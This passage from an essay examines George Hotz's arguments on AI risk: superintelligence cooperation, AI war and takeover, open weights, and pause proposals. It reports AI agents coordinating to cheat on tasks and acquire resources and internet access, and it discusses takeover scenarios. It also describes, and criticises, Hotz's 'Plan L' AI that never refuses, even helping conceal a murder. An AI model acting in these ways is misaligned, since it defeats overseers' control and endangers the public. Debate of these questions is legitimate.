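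Hotz had also relied on formal proof in his own argument. He told Leahy that if somebody built an AI a hundred times smarter today, it would take over Microsoft's entire cloud, but that it would fail if Microsoft had its own powerful AI formally verifying the cloud's security. Software that negotiates can be much smaller than software that runs a cloud, so if AIs can prove that a cloud is secure, they can probably also prove how negotiating software will behave.

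Hotz's third reply is that source code is the last thing he would show to someone he was negotiating with. Hiding it makes sense in ordinary haggling, because a buyer who can read the seller's lowest price will offer exactly that. But it is a mistake in the prisoner's dilemma, where a program that hides its code from FairBot gets at most 1 and one that FairBot can read and verify as cooperative gets 2. An AI with a separate negotiating program would also need to show only that program and could keep everything else secret.

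### Which code is really running?

A stronger objection than any of these three came from LessWrong, not from Hotz. An AI that receives a rival's source code has to know that the rival is really running it. Programmers call a version of this the "trusting trust" problem, after a lecture in which Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, could secretly insert a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source. Critch and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each institution can see the other's true procedures.

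One commenter imagined a solution in which every computer has a tamper-proof component that signs a report of exactly what is in memory. The commenter noted that a world that had agreed to install these components would already have a very powerful way to coordinate. Another commenter doubted that any practical solution exists and thought this was the crux.

The readable negotiating program has the same problem. As the commenter who proposed it admitted, rivals need to know that the AI behind the program will honor whatever it agrees to. Giving the program control of the resources at stake, like money in escrow, would help, but both sides would then have to trust whoever holds the escrow.

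Mowshowitz thought that methods already exist that would let ASIs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. A reader asked him for one that works in practice, which would have to do well against real competitors and run in a reasonable time as well as be impossible to exploit. The reader pointed out that even a program that always defects is impossible to exploit. By this reader's account, a program that moved at random won a 2013 tournament in which some entrants had tried programs like FairBot, though many of the entries had faults. So Hotz is wrong that the theory rules out cooperation, but nobody has shown that rivals who can't inspect each other's hardware could cooperate this way in practice.

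### When the game repeats

Rivals usually meet more than once, so they may be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that cooperation can become an equilibrium when a game repeats or when the players link it to other games. A norm such as tit-for-tat, in which each side cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move, can sustain that cooperation.

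With the payoffs in the table, a player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gets 3 and then 0, instead of 2 and 2. The player gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so defecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a next round is below one half. The threshold is the same for a player who defects forever, gaining 1 now and losing 1 in every later round.

For two AIs that expect to share the solar system for a long time, the chance of another round is well above one half. This is a serious problem for Hotz's prediction that AIs will defect on each other constantly for all time, because cooperation based on repeated interaction doesn't depend on source code, proofs or unusual decision theories. His argument is stronger if one AI could destroy the other in a single strike, because there might then be no next round and the threat of retaliation would deter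 little.

Repeated interaction does little to protect people, though, because tit-for-tat protects only a player who can punish defection. People become less able to do that as the gap between them and AIs widens.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents inside OpenAI that coordinated over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This is some evidence that AIs can work together against their makers' wishes, but cooperation among rival AIs would be stronger evidence than cooperation among similar models from one company.

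### Suppose they do fight

Near the end of the debate, Patel asked Hotz why humans would be safe even if the AIs never cooperated. Mowshowitz asked the same thing in his notes. Hotz had ended by describing superintelligences physically fighting each other over resources forever, and had said he was fine with it. Mowshowitz could not understand this position. He thought such a war would escalate much faster than Hotz realized, and that even a slow one would lead to a future with no humans and nothing humans value.

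This objection doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's theory of cooperation. Mowshowitz thought many listeners found that theory hard to believe, and that the case for doom didn't require it. For Hotz to be right, the AIs must keep fighting without a winner, since a winner would be the single ruler he fears. They also must not make peace, since that could lead to the alliance Yudkowsky expects, and they must leave people alone the whole time.

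The last condition is the hardest to believe. Jupiter may be worth more to AIs than Hotz is, but it is hundreds of millions of kilometers away. The chip factories and power stations that AIs would fight over first are on Earth, among people, so the fighting could kill a great many civilians even if no AI wanted them dead.

Hotz replied, as he did about the Dyson sphere, that all this is far off. He has never promised that people will stay in charge. In the geohot post on AI 2040, he writes that machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, are probably humanity's successor species in the long term, and that space suits them much better than it suits us. This view is coherent, but it replaces the claim that competition protects people with the weaker claim that competition gives them more time. How much more depends on the speed of the takeoff, which he had greatly underestimated.

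### World war as the good outcome

By November 2026 Hotz was worried that someone might win the competition. In *My Empire of Dirt* (geohot, 2026), posted on November 17, he accuses Anthropic of wanting to become the singleton. After recursive self-improvement, he writes, AI agents will supply all the demand in the economy by trading with one another, and suppliers and customers will no longer matter. He had not believed in AI doom because he thought nobody capable would be stupid enough to "summon the demon" and expect it to serve them, but he now thinks he has found such people.

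He adds that Anthropic's researchers and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wouldn't be needed in such a future either. Leahy had told him something very similar three years earlier about humans dropping out of the equilibrium, though Leahy attributed it to a technical failure rather than a company's ambition.

Hotz expects World War III to stop the singleton. He writes that the takeoff will not be fast enough to prevent a war and that not everyone will submit to domination. In 2023 he had offered a slow takeoff as a reason for calm, but he now expects it to give other countries time to attack. He doesn't think the war would end humanity, and he calls it "the good outcome". The alternative he has in mind comes from *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel in which an AI discovers a quantum trick for manipulating matter and takes control of everything at once. He is 99 percent sure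 that no such trick exists, but he would find such a takeover far more horrifying than war.

In Hotz's scenario, the rivalry that was supposed to keep people safe becomes a world war that he hopes they survive, and it may still not prevent domination. He predicts that China and its allies would "undoubtedly win" if the war lasted more than a year, because they can gather more resources and produce more. A winner that powerful, with the strongest surviving AI, would have a good chance of becoming the singleton.

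In the geohot post of November 30, Hotz is calmer about cyberwar, which he says wouldn't scare him as long as it stayed on computer networks, since people lived without the internet until fifty years ago. He thinks attackers could cause disruption on the scale of COVID in 2027, and that it might even be "a bit of a vacation". He prays that nobody gains enough of an advantage to think they can wipe everyone else out. He would rather face "uncompromising and unforgiving" nature than "tyrannical and cruel" psychopaths.

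## Do open models help attackers more than defenders, and is central control worse?

Hotz worries less about what AIs will do to people than about what people will do to one another with AI. His remedy for both is to give AI to everybody. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he tied this to a belief in democracy, arguing that anyone who trusts majority rule must already think good people outnumber bad ones. He called the alternative, in which only good people may have intelligence, "intelligence control" and found it horrifying. "It's not the machines you want to align, it's me," he complained of the people who work on AI safety.

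Fridman objected that a language model would make violence easier for somebody with malice and money but no know-how. Hotz replied that anyone who has to ask a chatbot how to blow up a building could never get the materials, which governments control to some extent. He added that somebody serious enough to build a bomb would also be serious enough to find the instructions without AI. Hotz may be right about the very stupid and the very determined, but Fridman was asking about the people in between, who are serious but get stuck.

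Hotz thinks restriction mostly helps governments and large companies. He told Fridman that he could probably still find security holes in web browsers, but could not exploit them slowly and steadily for five years, as an intelligence agency can. He thinks the agencies' strength is endurance, not better technology. AI agents that never get tired could give one person some of that endurance. This supports his case for spreading them, although a lone criminal would gain it too.

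Leahy asked what Hotz would do if the two of them discovered a powerful new algorithm in a basement. Hotz said he would immediately post it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He said that if they tried to keep it secret, federal agents would come and take it.

### When one attacker is enough

Leahy got Hotz to agree that posting the algorithm would also give it to people who want to kill everyone. Hotz replied that terrorists use Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and that Signal is still a great good. Leahy agreed about Signal and said the question was now whether AI is offense-dominant, meaning that attacking with it takes less money or effort than defending.

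In his opening statement, Hotz said that cryptography clearly favors the defender and nuclear bombs clearly favor the attacker, but that with AI "it's unclear". Leahy asked whether he would still want to distribute power widely if anyone could make a weapon in a kitchen that would destroy the universe. Hotz said that in such a world everybody is dead whatever they do. Leahy pointed out that Hotz was basing his policy on the assumption that offense does not win, and that even if it does, people might survive by agreeing not to build the weapon. Hotz said that this would take "some unbelievable degree of tyranny" and that he would rather die. He can make that choice for himself, but releasing dangerous technology to everyone also imposes it on other people.

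A hypothetical example shows why it matters so much whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Suppose a billion people have a powerful AI, and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, wants to cause a catastrophe. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To reduce that to 1 percent, defenders would have to make each attacker's chance a hundred times smaller. Good people outnumber bad ones by almost a million to one, but this helps only if they can use their own AIs to stop attacks.

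Fridman and Leahy put versions of this objection to Hotz in person. The blogger Scott Alexander had earlier argued against open AI in a post aimed at the founders of OpenAI. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) quotes Sam Altman saying that most humans are good and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. Hotz told Fridman almost exactly the same thing eight years later, but by then Altman's company had become Hotz's main example of the wrong approach.

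Alexander imagines a world so afraid of one country monopolizing the atomic bomb that its scientists invent a bomb that can be made from car parts and send every household the instructions. If a builder makes a mistake, the bomb destroys a hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are gone. He is warning about carelessness as well as malice. A responsible team may test an AI design before releasing it, but if the team publishes the design untested, "the most careless person in the world" decides when to switch the AI on.

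The danger is worse with published weights because nobody can recall them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it, watch for abuse or shut it off. It can't do any of this with copies people have downloaded, and anyone with the skill can retrain those copies to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Alexander's argument assumes a hard takeoff and an AI that is difficult to control. He grants that OpenAI's approach makes most sense if AI improves slowly and people can adjust it as they go. Hotz expects slow improvement, but he also thinks a weaker intelligence can't control a stronger one, so he accepts only one of the two conditions under which openness is safe. Alexander is less convincing about central control. He trusts the government to break up an AI monopoly, and he says he could put up with Google's Larry Page ruling the world if the alternative was probable extinction.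 But Hotz fears the government most, and Alexander says little about that.

### Can defenders fix the software first?

Hotz is most hopeful about defense in software. His hopes depend on AIs doing formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. A LessWrong commenter described how AIs might rewrite existing software piece by piece in a formal language, while people review the specifications and other AIs try to break in with full access to the code. Other commenters doubted this, saying that specifications are extremely hard to write, that combining even two simple ones adds a lot of complexity, and that real hardware never behaves exactly like the ideal machine in the proof.

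Hotz has also made an argument that weakens the case for his own solution. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), he wrote that a programmer who writes no bugs is working too slowly and will lose to competitors. He was discussing future AIs, but companies that have to defend themselves face the same pressure. If one company verifies all its code and its rival ships a year earlier, customers may well choose the rival, and then most people will be using software with vulnerabilities.

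His second reason, in the same post, was that it is harder to search for programs in Coq and Lean, languages for writing proofs that a computer can check. He thought this was why people rarely use them, and that it would slow an AI down as well. AI has since become much better at writing such proofs, so this reason is now weaker. The competitive pressure will last until verified code takes little more effort to write than ordinary code.

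Another way to help defenders is to let them use a strong model before attackers can, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Project Glasswing. A head start is valuable because an attacker needs only one hole, while a defender has to find the holes, fix them and get everyone to install the fix. Defenders get no head start if a lab publishes its weights on the day it finishes training, but the lab could give them the model for a few months and then publish. Hotz would presumably ask who picks the defenders, since large companies are likely to be chosen and a business as small as his might not be.

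The best open-weight models come from Chinese labs and are some months behind the best closed models. In the geohot post of November 30, Hotz says that he runs one of them, Kimi K3.1, on his own machines and expects to have a local model clearly smarter than him "in a year or two". He thanks the labs that publish their weights and suspects that people like DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng will be the heroes of this period. While open models lag, defenders can use the stronger closed models to find security holes before open ones can. So open models are safer today partly because some companies keep better models closed, which is the practice Hotz objects to.

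Hotz concedes in the same post that cyberattack may tip "hard to the attacker for a bit." This matters because his case for wide distribution depends on defenders being able to resist attackers. He doesn't conclude that anyone should withhold model weights, since he expects the advantage to be temporary and thinks people can live without the internet.

Neither reassurance is as strong as he makes it sound. Fifty years ago, hospitals, banks and food distributors had paper records and staff who knew how to work from them. Many no longer have either, so losing the internet now would be much worse than never having had it. The attackers' advantage should shrink as defenders repair old code, but if competitive programmers always write bugs, they will also keep creating new security holes.

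### Nobody can patch a human body overnight

Biology is a harder case for Hotz. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. The first fully tested COVID vaccine was authorized about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and vaccinating the world took much longer. A billion well-meaning people with AIs on their desks could do little to shorten these delays, because most of them can't test, manufacture or deliver a vaccine.

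Yudkowsky conceded in the debate that it would be difficult to kill everyone with a pathogen. This helps Hotz's case on extinction but much less on misuse, because a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people without endangering the species. Earlier in the debate, Yudkowsky had welcomed most economic growth, except in weapons, viruses and computer chips.

Hotz's best reply, which he gave to Fridman, is that instructions are not enough to build a bomb. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so society can control suppliers rather than models. It is reasonable to put some controls on suppliers. But under this argument open models are safe only if governments police the physical world effectively, and by July 2026 Hotz was asking for an AI that would help its owner get around governments.

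### Plan L against Plan A

In the July post on AI 2040, geohot sets out "Plan L, for local", in which everyone would have an AI on their own hardware that works only for them and never refuses a request. The AI would find the cheapest hotel room without favoring a company's partners, remove the ads from a Kindle, and make a printer work without the manufacturer's app. It would also disable the drunk-driving detector in his car and order equipment for making methamphetamine, for same-day delivery. In his last example, he has killed his wife and wants advice on not getting caught. He tried this one on ChatGPT and called it a failed alignment test when ChatGPT wasn't much help.

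The hotel, Kindle and printer examples make a good case that a personal AI should side with its owner against companies, but they don't show that it should help its owner murder someone. Hotz compares the AI to a gun, which fires for anyone who pulls the trigger, but a gun can't plan a crime or order supplies. He had assured Fridman that incompetent people would be unable to get dangerous materials, though an AI that never refuses would buy the materials for them.

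Plan L also conflicts with his earlier plan to befriend a superintelligence and set it free. He had warned Leahy that an AI would hate and kill anyone who told it what it couldn't do, but the AI in Plan L runs in his basement and does whatever he says. "If you can't kick it, it's not aligned with you," he writes. Perhaps he would treat a tool and a superintelligence differently, but he doesn't say in the post when a tool would become a superintelligence.

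Hotz wrote Plan L in response to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, whose recommendation is called Plan A. *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and the countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase modeled on nuclear deterrence. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. In its launch post, the AI Futures Project says it would have arrived in 2030 without the two governments' action.

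Hotz renamed the proposal "Plan A, for autocracy". The story includes an international body called the Consortium, which he described as world government with a science-fiction flavor. He predicted that a bigger nanny state would take away people's graphics chips, much as Franklin Roosevelt made Americans hand over their gold in 1933.

*AI 2040* addresses the charge, though it came out two days before his post. It argues that the present race is what leads to autocracy. Even if a company aligns its AIs, it says, a handful of people or a single person could control the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them to take over. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would spread power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, also list avoiding a concentration of power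 among the plan's aims.

Plan A favors more openness in research than Hotz did, because it would require companies to publish all their AI research, while he had left this voluntary. Their main disagreement is over hardware. To enforce the deal, governments would need to know where the world's AI chips are and be able to stop people using them, and Hotz has good reason to ask what else they would do with those powers.

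How far the inspectors would have to go depends on how much hardware a dangerous AI needs. They can ignore the computer in Hotz's basement if it needs an enormous data center, but not if somebody discovers a much more efficient way to train one. A critic on LessWrong thought Plan A did too little to prevent such a discovery, and was told that the Consortium tries to make most progress come from added computing power rather than better algorithms. If that failed, the rule that all research is public would give the discovery to everyone, including Alexander's most careless person in the world. Alexander still introduced the plan warmly in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he calls it a wish list and not a prediction.

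*AI 2040* says that most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. Plan L would benefit from such a story. It would have to explain what happens once an AI that never refuses can help its owner start a pandemic, which Hotz's post doesn't address.

### Pausing without a tyrant

In 2023, Leahy wanted a pause of a few years by default, until researchers better understood how intelligence grows with computing power. Hotz answered that this wrongly treats the world without AI as safe, when nuclear weapons could destroy it at any minute. He compared AI with the driver-assistance device his company sells, arguing that it would be a mistake to ban the device for causing one accident if it prevents five. The reasoning is sound, but applying it requires a count of the harm with and without the technology, which a car company can make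 for crashes but nobody can make for superintelligence.

By November 30, 2026, Hotz had moved some way toward Leahy. He wrote that he would be on board "if we could somehow magically pause AI", but he feared that in practice a pause would centralize power. This fits his older view that he can respect a ban on AI for everybody but not one that exempts trusted authorities. Unlike a magical pause that stopped every government and company at once, a real one would need enforcers, who might go on using AI themselves or keep their powers after the pause ended. Hotz also wished for better institutions, and linked to a post by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as an example of who should staff them. His objection is therefore mainly to the people who would run a pause, and a well-designed agreement might meet some of it.

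Leahy thought Hotz exaggerated how bad government control is. He asked who lives in greater fear, a typical American or a typical person in Somalia, which he described as having no government. Hotz said the person in Somalia does, but added that there "you have a chance". Leahy asked why he didn't live there, then. Hotz compared himself to a tiger in a zoo that is too weak to give up the free meat. He also said America was a better place to build an AI that could design him a spaceship and get him off the planet. His answer suggests that he finds a fair amount of central control tolerable when the alternative is real anarchy.

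Leahy also argued that a restriction is not always tyranny. People who join a pact against doomsday weapons give up the freedom to build one, and most would think that a small sacrifice. Hotz believed the trust this requires was possible only in a group small enough for its members to know one another. The Biological Weapons Convention is mixed evidence for his view. Nearly every country has joined it, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after signing.

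Some people who take AI risk more seriously than Hotz did in 2023 share his concern about liberty. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, works on AI safety. In *All Watched Over* (July 2026), he accepts that the risks are real but points out that governments have often used real threats to take away freedoms. There were many Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. Barak thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case. He wants no party, including the AI itself, to have a monopoly on intelligence, and he doubts that centralized means can lead to a decentralized future.

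Barak would not endorse Plan L, however. He thinks developers can and should train guardrails into their models, and he trusts checks and balances and the democratic process more than everyone having their own machine. He also sees a difficulty that Hotz tends to overlook. Personal computers spread power in the 1970s because computers were getting smaller and cheaper, but the strongest AIs need ever larger data centers. An American household socket supplies about 1.5 kilowatts, and a one-gigawatt data center uses more than half a million times as much. Even if Hotz and a government had identical weights, the government could run vastly more copies. Limiting any one organization's share of computing power, which Hotz discussed with Leahy, would reduce this gap more than open weights would, but somebody would have to enforce that limit too.

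Yudkowsky and Leahy would probably object to Barak's examples because Americans could later recognize McCarthyism as an overreaction, but if people did too little about a superintelligence and it killed everyone, nobody would be alive to correct the mistake. Barak and Hotz could answer that a government with a monopoly on superintelligence might also never let its people correct the mistake of giving it that power.
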